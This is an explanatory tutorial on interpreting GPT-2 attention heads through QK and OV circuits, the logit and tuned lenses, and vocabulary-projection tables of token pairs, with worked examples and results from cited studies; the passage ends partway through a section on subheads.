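# Interpreting attention heads in GPT-2 with the logit lens and QK-circuit projections

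## How an attention head in GPT-2 works

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI published in 2019. It assigns a probability to every word or word piece that could come next in a text. It is a transformer, a type of neural network that uses attention heads, which are small components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. In "The cat sat on the", a head can carry information about the cat to the final "the", where the model predicts the next word.

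Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain such models by studying their internal workings, want to know what each head responds to and what it passes on. GPT-2 is a convenient subject because anyone can download its weights (the numbers learned in training), and they haven't changed since 2019, though newer models perform much better. Its heads are hard to interpret because they handle only lists and grids of unlabeled numbers.

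### From text to vectors and back

GPT-2 works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced the model in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They built its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens with byte-pair encoding, which starts from the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges frequent neighbours into new units. Common words have their own token, and rarer words consist of several.

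Without restrictions, the procedure filled the vocabulary with variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so the team stopped it from merging letters with punctuation. They made an exception for spaces, so a word's token includes the space before it. In an example from Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, the model's page in a widely used software library, "Hello" at the start of a text is token 15496, while "Hello" after a space is token 18435. The two tokens have separate vectors. Ranked lists of GPT-2's tokens often include such near-duplicates side by side.

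The embedding matrix E has one row for each token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 small, the smallest of the four versions that OpenAI trained, each row holds 768 numbers, a length called the model's width. A second matrix has one row for each of the 1,024 positions that a text can fill. The model adds the token's row to the position's row to get the first hidden state at that position, the vector that the layers then add to.

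| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 24 |
| Heads per layer | 12 | 16 |
| Heads in total | 144 | 384 |
| Width of a hidden state | 768 | 1,024 |
| Width of a head | 64 | 64 |
| Inner width of an MLP block | 3,072 | 4,096 |

The layer counts and widths come from Radford and colleagues, and the head counts come from a list of model settings on GitHub. A head's width is the model's width divided by the number of heads per layer, which gives 64 in both versions.

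Each layer has an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Only the attention block moves information between positions, because the MLP block processes each position separately. The MLP block multiplies the hidden state by one matrix to get 3,072 numbers, applies the GELU function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to 768 numbers. GELU leaves large positive values almost unchanged and flattens negative ones towards zero.

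The attention and MLP blocks each add their output to the hidden state rather than replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and most researchers now use that term. They describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and every layer reads from it and adds to it.

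Radford and colleagues placed layer norm at the input of each block to put the hidden state on a standard scale. Layer norm subtracts the mean of the 768 coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. It changes only the copy that the block receives, so the hidden state itself remains a sum. At the end of GPT-2 small, that sum consists of one token embedding, one position vector, 144 head outputs, 12 MLP outputs and a fixed offset from each attention block. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use this additivity to measure how much each component contributes to the score of a predicted token.

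The way back to words, the unembedding, is short. In OpenAI's own code, of which DagsHub hosts a copy, the last hidden state goes through a final layer norm and then meets the embedding matrix a second time:

logits = LN(x) E^T

Each logit is the dot product of the normalised hidden state with one token's row of E. Many models learn a separate matrix for computing logits, but GPT-2 uses the same 50,257 rows that embed its input tokens. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by their sum.

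### One head on a short prompt

For the five-token prompt "The cat sat on the", a head in a middle layer receives five hidden states after layer norm, x_0 to x_4. The head has its own four weight matrices. W_Q, W_K and W_V are each 768 × 64, and W_O is 64 × 768.

The model is about to predict what follows the last token, so consider position 4. It is the destination, the position that attends. The candidates to attend to, which are positions 0 to 4, are the sources. (Both words already appear in a comment in OpenAI's code, which notes that information flows from source to destination.) The head first computes a query for the destination and a key for every source:

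q_4 = x_4 W_Q

k_j = x_j W_K

All of these have 64 numbers. The query represents what the destination looks for, and a key represents what a source offers for matching. Their dot product, divided by the square root of the head's width, is the attention score:

s_4j = q_4 · k_j / 8

GPT-2 also adds learned bias vectors to the queries, keys and values, which the equations here omit. The position vectors affect the score through the hidden states.

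Suppose the five scores are 0, 2, 1, 0 and −1 (invented numbers). Softmax turns them into attention weights of about 0.08, 0.59, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.03, which add up to one, so the head attends mostly to "cat". If the destination were an earlier token, the code would set the scores of all later positions to minus ten billion. Softmax turns those scores into weights of zero, so no position can draw on text that comes after it.

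The softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all five scores would leave the weights unchanged. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) lists this invariance among the exact symmetries of attention. A score of 2 therefore matters only in comparison with the scores of the other sources for the same destination.

The second half of the computation decides what the head passes on. Each source has a value, v_j = x_j W_V, again with 64 numbers, and the head averages the values using the attention weights:

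z_4 = 0.08 v_0 + 0.59 v_1 + 0.22 v_2 + 0.08 v_3 + 0.03 v_4

Multiplying z_4 by W_O gives a vector of 768 numbers, and the model adds it to the residual stream at position 4. The other eleven heads of the layer do the same in parallel with their own matrices, and none of them uses another's result.

The code arranges that last step differently, joining the twelve 64-number averages into one vector of 768 numbers and multiplying it by a single large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same calculation. The large matrix can be split into twelve blocks of 64 rows, one per head, so the product is a sum of twelve separate contributions. It is therefore legitimate to study one head alone.

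### Where to look and what to move

Queries, keys and values are stages in a calculation, and the algebra lets one skip them. Write out the score for any destination i and source j:

s_ij = (x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^T / 8 = x_i W_Q W_K^T x_j^T / 8

The head's scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through their product, W_QK = W_Q W_K^T. This 768 × 768 matrix maps two hidden states to one number. It is not symmetric, so the score of "the" attending to "cat" generally differs from the score of "cat" attending to "the".

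The output simplifies in the same way. Because the attention weights a_ij are plain numbers, W_O can move inside the sum:

output_i = (Σ_j a_ij x_j W_V) W_O = Σ_j a_ij x_j W_OV, with W_OV = W_V W_O

W_OV maps a hidden state to the vector the head would write if it attended only to that state. Elhage and colleagues derived both matrices and call them the QK circuit and the OV circuit. They treat vectors as columns, so they write the products in the other order. They studied small models with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, and they note that much of the mathematics was already known. The algebra of a single head also applies to GPT-2 once one accounts for biases and layer norm. Most of layer norm is a fixed operation that one can merge into the head's weights in advance. The exception is the division by the standard deviation, which is a single number for each position.

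This split separates where a head attends from what it moves. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which they run the model once to record all the attention weights, then run it again with those weights frozen. In the second run, every head is a linear function of the hidden states it reads, and W_OV alone determines what it does with them.

The separation also limits what one head can do. Suppose a head in a one-layer model raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Its QK matrix must give "keep" a high score from both "in" and "at", and its OV matrix must turn "keep" into support for both "mind" and "bay". The head then also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the OV matrix produces the same output from "keep" whether "in" or "at" attends to it. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the small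 models they examined.

In GPT-2 small, W_QK and W_OV each have 589,824 entries, but each is the product of two thinner matrices with 98,304 entries in total. W_OV first maps its input to a vector of 64 numbers, then uses those numbers to weight a sum of the 64 rows of W_O. Its rank, the number of independent directions it can produce, is therefore at most 64, a limit that *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) also derives. W_QK has the same limit because it also maps through 64 dimensions.

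Each head can write to at most 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, and at least 704 dimensions of the source token's hidden state have no effect on what it writes. These dimensions need not line up with the coordinates, and two heads can use entirely different ones. In GPT-2 medium, each head is also limited to 64 dimensions, out of 1,024.

### Why a head's own coordinates mean nothing

It is tempting to look inside the bottleneck directly, and to ask for instance what the 17th number of a query stands for. The question has no answer. Take any invertible matrix A with 64 rows and columns, replace W_Q by W_Q A, and replace W_K by W_K A^-T, where A^-T is the transpose of A's inverse. Then

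(W_Q A)(W_K A^-T)^T = W_Q A A^-1 W_K^T = W_Q W_K^T

Every query and key now consists of different numbers, but every score is unchanged. For example, with two coordinates instead of 64, the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) have dot product 3 + 2 = 5. If A has rows (1, −2) and (0, 1), the query becomes (1, 0) and the key becomes (5, 1), and their dot product is still 5. The change has set the query's largest number to zero without affecting any output of the model.

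The value and output matrices have the same kind of symmetry as the query and key matrices. Replacing W_V by W_V B and W_O by B^-1 W_O, for any invertible B, leaves W_OV unchanged. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes both symmetries and concludes that W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O affect attention only through the products W_QK and W_OV. The symmetries still hold with GPT-2's biases, since one can transform the biases along with the weights.

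Each head has its own A and B, with 4,096 entries each, so there is considerable freedom in choosing them. GPT-2 has more of this freedom than many later models, which encode position by rotating queries and keys in pairs of coordinates. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) shows that in such models A can only rotate and rescale within each pair, so a head of width 64 has 64 free numbers in A, compared with 4,096 in GPT-2.

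*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that, if the matrices have full rank and the heads differ from one another, these changes of basis and reordering the heads are the only ways to change an attention layer's weights without changing the function it computes. W_QK and W_OV therefore contain exactly the information about a head's weights that can be determined from its behaviour.

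Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours some of the equivalent settings over others, as *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) notes. It can determine how the size of a score is divided between query and key. But it cannot give the individual axes a meaning, because the usual penalty depends on the sum of the squared weights, which stays the same when the 64 coordinates are rotated.

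In an MLP block, GELU acts on each of the 3,072 inner numbers separately, so mixing those numbers would change the result, and it makes sense to ask what a single one responds to. An attention head has no such step between W_Q and W_K, or between W_V and W_O.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that a method that depends on the factors can give different results for equivalent models. Kim multiplied the query weights of individual heads by a constant and divided the key weights by the same constant, in trained models that included GPT-2 medium and large. This left the predictions unchanged but changed the gradient-based scores that engineers use to decide which heads to remove. In the most extreme case, an ELECTRA sentiment classifier, two equivalent versions of the model led to lists of 22 heads to remove that differed in four places. After the removal, one version classified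 94.84% of the test sentences correctly and the other 50.92%, which is close to chance.

### Back in the residual stream

To interpret a query, key or value, we therefore first have to map it into the residual stream with the head's own matrices. The model already does this for values when it computes v_j W_O = x_j W_OV, the vector that the head adds to the stream when it attends fully to source j. Multiplying a query by W_K^T gives q_i W_K^T = x_i W_QK, a vector of 768 numbers whose dot product with a source's hidden state, divided by 8, is the attention score. The further a source's hidden state extends in this vector's direction, the higher its score. Multiplying a key by W_Q^T gives the corresponding direction for the destination's hidden state. The matrices A and B cancel from all three products, so these vectors are the same in every equivalent version of the model.

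Single coordinates of the residual stream are not much more meaningful than those of a query. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour (in GPT-2 one first has to merge layer norm's gains into the neighbouring weights). The rotation also turns the token embeddings, so the dot product of a hidden state with the embedding of "cat" stays the same. The vocabulary therefore provides 50,257 fixed reference points, each with a readable name, and no comparable set exists for the 64 numbers inside a head.

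GPT-2 makes this comparison with the vocabulary once, after its last layer, but the arithmetic works for any vector of 768 numbers. Researchers call the method the logit lens when they apply it to hidden states partway through the model. Multiplying W_QK or W_OV by the embedding matrix on both sides gives a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. But OpenAI trained only the final hidden state to produce sensible scores for words, and even a random vector produces a ranked list of tokens. Can people read a head's vectors and matrices as words, and do those words describe what the head does?

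## The logit lens

The simplest way to read an internal vector as words is to treat it as if it were the model's last hidden state. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *interpreting GPT* (2020), tried this on GPT-2 and named the method the logit lens. It has four steps:

1. Take the hidden state h_l at one position after layer l.
2. Apply the model's final layer norm to it.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding, which in GPT-2 is E^T, to get 50,257 logits.
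4. Sort the tokens by their logits and read the top of the list.

As a formula:

LogitLens(h_l) = LN(h_l) E^T

After the last layer, this is exactly how GPT-2 computes its prediction. Applied earlier, it gives the prediction that the model would make if it stopped there. Applying softmax afterwards doesn't change the order of the tokens. The method requires no training, since every number in it comes from the model. (The 2020 plots skip the final layer norm's learned gains and offsets; later studies usually include them.)

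### How the guesses change with depth

nostalgebraist used GPT-2's largest version, which has 48 layers and a width of 1,600, and gave it part of the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. At one point the text breaks off after "an aut", the start of "an autoregressive language model". In some of the earlier layers the top token is "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor", a real word from neuroscience. Later layers switch to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the top token is at first "million" and ends up as a comma, though the abstract continues with "billion". The early guess is closer in kind to the right answer than the final one.

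The logit lens sometimes produces nonsense at the first few layers. At later layers it produces tokens of a suitable type, such as the right part of speech, and then better predictions. By the middle of the network, the model's final top token usually already ranks near the top, and the remaining layers mostly reorder the leading candidates.

Before the first layer, the lens returns the input token, because E is both the embedding and the unembedding matrix. After a single layer, the input token no longer ranked first, and the distribution already looked more like the final output than like the input. nostalgebraist had expected the middle layers to shift gradually from the input token to the predicted one.

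That comparison used KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A reader pointed out that it isn't a true distance, since swapping the two distributions changes the result. When nostalgebraist measured from the input instead, the jump after the first layer was much smaller. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high out of 50,257 tokens.

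One test shows why those lower ranks matter. In a text that contains the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the token reaches the top of the list only in the very last layers. The model must have kept some record of the first "plasma" to copy it. At that first occurrence, the input token did stay unusually high in the ranking through the layers, but a list of only the top few tokens would not have included it.

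### Why it can work, and what it assumes

The residual stream is a sum, so the final hidden state equals h_l plus what the later layers add. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) defines the logit lens as the result of setting those later additions to zero. This leaves the part of the final prediction that h_l supplies directly, apart from the rescaling in layer norm.

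A sum alone doesn't guarantee a readable result. nostalgebraist imagines a model that rotates its hidden states at every layer and adjusts its weights to match. This model would make the same predictions as GPT-2, but its middle layers would decode to gibberish. The lens therefore assumes that the middle layers represent a token with the same directions as the last layer.

We can expect this to hold roughly for two reasons. First, a block that outputs zero leaves the hidden state unchanged, so the directions stay the same by default, and rotating them requires a nonzero output. Second, GPT-2's training probably favoured small changes at each layer, because weight decay penalises the squares of the weights. If one layer makes a change of size 1, the penalty is 1, but if ten layers each make a change of size 0.1, the total penalty is only 10 × 0.01, or 0.1.

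This explanation came after the fact, but Belrose and colleagues found some support for it in Pythia 6.9B, a model built for research. When they removed its layers one at a time, only the loss of the first layer did serious damage, which suggests that neighbouring layers can easily process each other's inputs. This result also fits the abrupt change that nostalgebraist saw after GPT-2's first layer.

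GPT-2's use of the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens also helps. If a head simply copied a source token's embedding to another position, the lens would rank that token first.

### Where it breaks down

In 2021, nostalgebraist tried the lens on GPT-Neo, a family of open models similar to GPT-2, and found that it extracted little of use. Running the intermediate activations through the model's last layer before decoding them helped only partly. On one prompt, even this version gave no sensible tokens for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. Belrose and colleagues had similar trouble with BLOOM and the smallest OPT model. In more than half the layers of both models, the top token was often the input token.

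A plausible-looking list can also mislead. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities for GPT-Neo-2.7B over many texts and compared this average with that of the model's actual predictions. In most layers the two differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, because the lens is biased towards certain tokens whatever the text. For comparison, the average predictions of the 160-million and 12-billion-parameter versions of Pythia differ by only 0.0068 bits.

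*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* traces the logit lens's failures to two features of hidden states. First, later layers may add roughly the same vector every time, and the model may come to depend on it. The logit lens replaces those layers' output with zero, which would then give the unembedding a state it does not normally receive. Second, the representation drifts with depth. In Pythia 12B, two coordinates with very large variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics from there on. Even without those two, hidden states are less similar the further apart their layers are.

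GPT-2 is one of the models on which the plain lens works reasonably well, so it is a good subject for vocabulary projection. However, success with GPT-2 is weak evidence that the method will work on other models.

### The tuned lens

To correct for both problems, Belrose and colleagues put a small trained step, which they call a translator, before the logit lens. Each layer has its own:

TunedLens(h_l) = LN(h_l A_l + b_l) E^T

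The vector b_l approximates what the later layers add on average, and the matrix A_l maps the layer's directions onto those of the last layer. For GPT-2 small, A_l is 768 × 768, so each translator has about 590,000 parameters. Training a new unembedding for every layer instead would require 38.6 million parameters per layer. "Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" reports that this alternative was slower to train and often gave worse predictions.

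Each translator starts by changing nothing, so the tuned lens begins as the logit lens. Training then brings its output as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. It uses these as the target instead of the actual next word because a translator trained on the next word could learn patterns that the model hasn't learned. Training runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of translators for one model takes less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

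The tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better in all the model families the team tested. The team also checked whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model. In layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they searched for the directions with the most influence on the lens's output, then replaced the hidden state's component along each direction with its average value. The directions with the most influence on the lens's output also tended to have the most influence on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. None had a large effect on the lens but little on the model.

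Because of this correction, a tuned-lens list shows what the model will probably predict in the end, whereas a logit-lens list shows what a hidden state already contributes to the prediction. If a direction in layer 5 usually leads later layers to promote "Paris", the translator can learn to decode that direction as "Paris" before any layer has promoted it.

The Jacobian lens, a 2026 method, replaces the trained translator with a measurement. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes calculating how small changes to a middle hidden state would alter the final hidden states at the same and later positions, then averaging the result over many prompts. The method's value for GPT-2 is uncertain because the blog post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce it on that model.

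### Decoding one component at a time

The logit lens can also decode the output of a single attention head. The tuned lens works better on hidden states, but it is less suited to single heads because its translators are fitted to whole hidden states, and a head's output is only one of the terms that sum to a hidden state.

The vector b_l compensates for what all the later layers add, so it should be added once to the total, not to every head's output. The matrix A_l poses a subtler problem because it relies on correlations between different parts of a hidden state. In the "Paris" example, the translator would attribute to a head a word that other components supply later.

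Queries and keys raise a further difficulty. A query mapped into the residual stream affects the attention score only through its dot product with hidden states. If A_l transforms the hidden states, the query's direction must be multiplied by the inverse transpose of A_l to keep the score unchanged. Applying A_l to both the query and the hidden states would change the score.

Belrose and colleagues tried their translators on weights. They took the main output directions of the OV matrices in a small Pythia model, decoded each into a list of tokens, and scored the lists by how similar their tokens were in meaning. The table shows the average scores for these matrices and for matrices with randomly shuffled entries.

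| | Real OV matrices | Shuffled matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.116 | 0.070 |
| Tuned lens | 0.167 | 0.116 |

The tuned lens raised the score for real heads by 0.050 and for meaningless matrices by 0.046. The team still counts the slightly wider gap as a benefit, though both lenses did poorly in early tests on larger models. A shuffled matrix under the tuned lens scored as well as a real one under the logit lens, so a coherent list of words is weak evidence unless one knows how coherent a random vector's list would be.

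Even with the plain logit lens, one has to decide how to apply layer norm, which divides a vector by its standard deviation. One can divide the head's output by its own standard deviation, as if it were a complete hidden state, or by the standard deviation of the full hidden state, as the model does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head's output has a standard deviation of 0.5, the full hidden state has a standard deviation of 10, and the head's dot product with the vector for "cat", after centring and gains, is 6. If we divide by the full state's standard deviation, the head adds 6 / 10 = 0.6 to the logit of "cat". This multiplies the odds of "cat" against a token the head doesn't affect by 1.8. If we divide by the standard deviation of the head's own output instead, the head appears to add 6 / 0.5 = 12, which would multiply the odds by more than 160,000.

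Contributions add up to the model's actual logits only when layer norm uses the scale of the full hidden state, so this is the right scale for comparing heads or measuring how much one matters. The choice of scale doesn't affect a ranked list, because dividing every score by the same positive number leaves the order unchanged, as long as one leaves out layer norm's learned offsets. Those offsets would add the same preference for certain tokens to every list and could swamp a small vector. When someone decodes weights without running any text, there is no full hidden state to take a scale from, so only the ranking is meaningful.

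Published work varies in how it treats layer norm. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, note that researchers often leave it out of their equations to keep the additive structure visible.

### Vectors that work but don't decode

A vector can also have a strong effect on the model without decoding to sensible words. The clearest evidence comes from function vectors, which make a model carry out a task when added to its residual stream. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (April 2026), Nadaf built them for 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, forming a past tense or giving a word's first letter. Each task's vector is the mean hidden state over prompts with worked examples minus the mean over prompts without them.

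The study tested 72 combinations of task and model, using six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral. Steering counted as a success if the model then answered more than 10% of the questions correctly. The logit lens was applied to the models' hidden states without steering. It counted as a success if, at its best layer, the right token was among the top ten for more than 10% of the questions.

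| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens doesn't find it | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf expected cases where the lens shows the answer but steering fails, but found more cases where steering works and the lens doesn't show the answer. In the most striking case, the capitals task on the base Llama model, adding the function vector at layer 4 gave 88% correct answers, while the lens never showed the right token for more than 5.6% of the questions.

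Part of that gap probably comes from the scoring. Steering was counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, but the lens was counted as correct only if it predicted the answer as the next token. When Nadaf applied the lens to the steered Llama model, it still predicted the capital at most 7.8% of the time. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own next-token prediction, so many of the steered outputs scored as correct must have started with some other token.

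A check with a tuned lens also gives limited evidence. It left 13 of 14 such cases unresolved (this part of the study had more cases than the original ten), but its translators only rescaled and shifted each coordinate separately. Unlike the full matrices of Belrose and colleagues, they couldn't undo a rotation. A small neural network trained on the hidden states recovered the answer in five of the original ten cases, so in those five the information was present in a form that the unembedding doesn't pick up.

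Nadaf decoded the function vectors themselves, normalising each one alone. This result doesn't depend on the scoring, and it bears most directly on attention heads. Even the vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy decoded to fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "aday". On average, at most 3.5% of the top 50 tokens were correct answers to any question in the task. These vectors seem to act by changing what later layers compute. A head's output can do the same, so an unreadable token list doesn't prove that the head does nothing.

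As of late 2026, researchers can also turn activations into whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe a hidden state in prose and another to rebuild the state from the description. The rebuilt state recovers 60 to 80% of the original's variance, but the descriptions sometimes include invented details. In tests reported in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), such explanations always matched the correct account of a hidden state better than accounts of other states, but they matched it better than fluent versions with false claims only 56 to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%.

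## Reading a head's weights as a table of token pairs

The logit lens decodes vectors that GPT-2 computes while it processes a text. A head's weights don't depend on the text, so one can decode them without running the model at all. To do this, we pass every token's embedding through the head's QK or OV matrix and take the dot product of each result with every token's embedding:

QK table = E W_QK E^T

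OV table = E W_OV E^T

Each token table has 50,257 rows and 50,257 columns, one for each token in the vocabulary.

In the QK table, rows are destination tokens and columns are source tokens. The entry in row "the" and column "cat" is the attention score, before the division by 8, that "the" would give to "cat" if both hidden states were the tokens' embeddings. The largest entries in a row show which sources get the highest scores from that destination, and those in a column show which destinations give that source the highest scores.

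In the OV table, rows are source tokens and columns are output tokens. The entry in row "cat" and column "dog" is the amount the head would add to the logit of "dog" if it attended only to "cat", ignoring layer norm's rescaling. Each row is therefore a logit-lens list for one source token, and each column shows how much each source token promotes one output token. Neither table includes GPT-2's biases or position vectors.

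### A small example

Suppose a model has three tokens, a width of 2 and a head of width 1. The embeddings are (1, 0) for "the", (0, 2) for "cat" and (1, 1) for "sat". W_Q is the column (1, 0), W_K and W_V are both the column (0, 1), and W_O is the row (0, 1).

The query of each token is then its first coordinate, and the key is its second. Multiplying them gives the QK table:

| Destination | Source "the" | Source "cat" | Source "sat" |
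|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| "cat" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "sat" | 0 | 2 | 1 |

"The" gives "cat" a score of 2, but "cat" gives "the" a score of 0. For the OV table, the value of "cat" is 2, so the head writes (0, 2), whose dot product with the embedding of "cat" is 4:

| Source | Output "the" | Output "cat" | Output "sat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "cat" | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| "sat" | 0 | 2 | 1 |

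Together, the tables show that a "the" will attend to an earlier "cat" and that the head will then promote "cat" as the next word.

A full table for GPT-2 has about 2.5 billion entries and would take up 10 gigabytes, and GPT-2 small has 288 such tables. They don't need to be stored, because each table is the product of two thin matrices with 3.2 million numbers apiece. The QK table is (E W_Q)(E W_K)^T, and the OV table is (E W_V)(W_O E^T). To find the 50 largest entries in a table, one can calculate a thousand rows at a time and keep only the 50 largest entries found so far. Studying one token requires only a single row or column.

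### Skip-trigrams and copying

Elhage and colleagues used these tables to interpret small models that had no MLP blocks. In a one-layer model, the heads read the token embeddings directly, so the tables describe almost exactly what the heads do with tokens.

Each head in such a model implements a set of skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "source … destination output", such as "keep … in mind". The small example above contains the skip-trigram "cat … the cat". A head with the skip-trigram "Israel … K nes" promotes "nes" when the current token is "K" and "Israel" appears earlier, continuing "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

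Some skip-trigrams make sense only if one knows how the model splits text. The word "Ralph" is a single token after a space but becomes "R" and "alph" without the space. Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and promote "alph".

Most heads in the one-layer models used much of their capacity for copying, meaning that a source token promotes itself and similar tokens. Elhage and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues of the OV table to detect copying without reading its billions of entries. An eigenvector of this table is a weighted mix of tokens that the head turns into a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. When the eigenvalue is positive, the tokens in the mix raise each other's logits as a group. A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model had mostly positive eigenvalues.

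The calculation takes little compute because the nonzero eigenvalues of (E W_V)(W_O E^T) are the same as those of W_O E^T E W_V, which has only 64 rows and columns. In the small example, this matrix is the single number 0 × 0 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the table's diagonal, here 0 + 4 + 1, so positive eigenvalues mean that attending to a token raises that token's own logit on average.

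Positive eigenvalues don't guarantee that a head copies every token. A table with rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet its first token lowers its own logit. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, but not proof. They also found heads in slightly larger models that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words without repeating a token.

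A head may have a zero where one would expect a large number because another head already performs that function. Attention scores are comparable only within a row, so a list of the largest entries in the whole QK table can be misleading.

### Extending the tables to GPT-2

A head in layer 10 of GPT-2 takes as input hidden states that ten layers have already changed, rather than token embeddings, so it is less clear what its tables describe. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) offers a justification for such tables that applies to any layer. It starts from the logit lens's assumption that a hidden state x can be read as the list of scores x E^T, leaving out layer norm and biases.

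Suppose R is a matrix with one row per token for which E^T R is the identity matrix. R is then a right-inverse of E^T, and multiplying by E^T and then by R returns any hidden state unchanged. One can insert this pair on both sides of W_QK without changing the score:

x_i W_QK x_j^T = (x_i E^T)(R W_QK R^T)(x_j E^T)^T

The outer factors are the token lists for the destination and the source, so the matrix in the middle determines how each pair of tokens in those lists contributes to the attention score. For the output, the same step gives

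x_j W_OV E^T = (x_j E^T)(R W_OV E^T)

where the matrix on the right turns the source's token list into the list for what the head writes.

Many matrices satisfy the condition on R. The standard choice is the pseudo-inverse, E(E^T E)^-1, but Dar and colleagues use E. This gives the same two tables, E W_QK E^T and E W_OV E^T, but the equations are no longer exact. They would hold, up to a constant factor, only if the embeddings were spread evenly in all directions, and several earlier studies had found that the embeddings aren't.

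Dar and colleagues accept this error because people read only the top of a list. They wanted an inverse that still works after all but the k largest entries are set to zero, a property they call keep-k robustness. To test this, they drew 300 random vectors and compared each pair's true dot product with the one computed from lists shortened to 1,000 entries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the transpose scored 0.83 and the pseudo-inverse scored 0.10.

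In GPT-2 medium, the transpose also did better than the pseudo-inverse for lists of 10 to 500 tokens, though the two were about equal on actual hidden states. The pseudo-inverse did better for much longer lists. In GPT-2 large, it did better at most list lengths, but its results varied so erratically that the team still recommends the transpose.

Dar and colleagues also give a simpler argument for the transpose that needs no inverse. The entry e_s W_OV e_t^T measures how similar the head's output for token s is to the embedding of token t, as in the one-layer models. This interpretation describes exactly what the head would do with the embedding of s, but it doesn't show whether the head ever receives anything like that embedding.

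If different models share the vocabulary as a coordinate system, we should be able to move a hidden state from one model to another. Dar and colleagues tested this by projecting hidden states from GPT-2 medium onto the vocabulary and then back into GPT-2 small, whose last three layers they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They used the pseudo-inverse here because the token lists did not need to be readable. Three of 11 attempts reached about 70% accuracy, and the others did not clearly beat the 50% expected from guessing. The shared coordinates therefore seem to preserve some information, but not reliably.

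### Relations in GPT-2 medium

Dar and colleagues calculated the tables for all 384 heads of GPT-2 medium and looked at the 50 largest entries in each. The OV tables of some heads contained recognisable relations:

| Head | Examples of pairs in the OV table | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| L21H7 | "Marsh" and "Marshall", "Hug" and "Hughes" | Start of a name and full name |
| L19H13 | "G" and "vernment", "N" and "farious" | First letter and last token of a word |
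| L20H9 | "on" and "behalf", "under" and "regime" | Preposition and noun |
| L16H6 | "Chennai" and "Mumbai", "Scotland" and "Ireland" | Related places |
| L19H4 | "realise" and "Whilst", "colour" and "Whilst" | British usage |

Some QK tables have patterns as well. In L22H5, surnames such as "Smith" and "Jones" pair with name endings such as "ovich" and "opoulos". L17H6 pairs legal terms such as "legal" and "sentencing", and L19H12 mostly pairs recent years with each other or with words such as "Bulletin". Other QK tables are harder to interpret. Many of the top pairs in L16H13 contain "hindsight", but its partners include "sugg", "ECA" and "Jinn".

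The team chose these heads by hand, and for some lists they removed pairs of identical tokens or removed tokens that didn't occur in a collection of film reviews. The lists show that some heads have readable tables, but not how many do. They also cover very little of each table. Nearly all of the top 50 pairs for L19H4 contain "Whilst", so that list mostly describes the head's effect on one word.

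### Subheads

Dar and colleagues also split each head into smaller parts. A product of two matrices is a sum over their shared dimension, so with 64 dimensions

W_QK = Σ_m q_m k_m^T

W_OV = Σ_m v_m o_m

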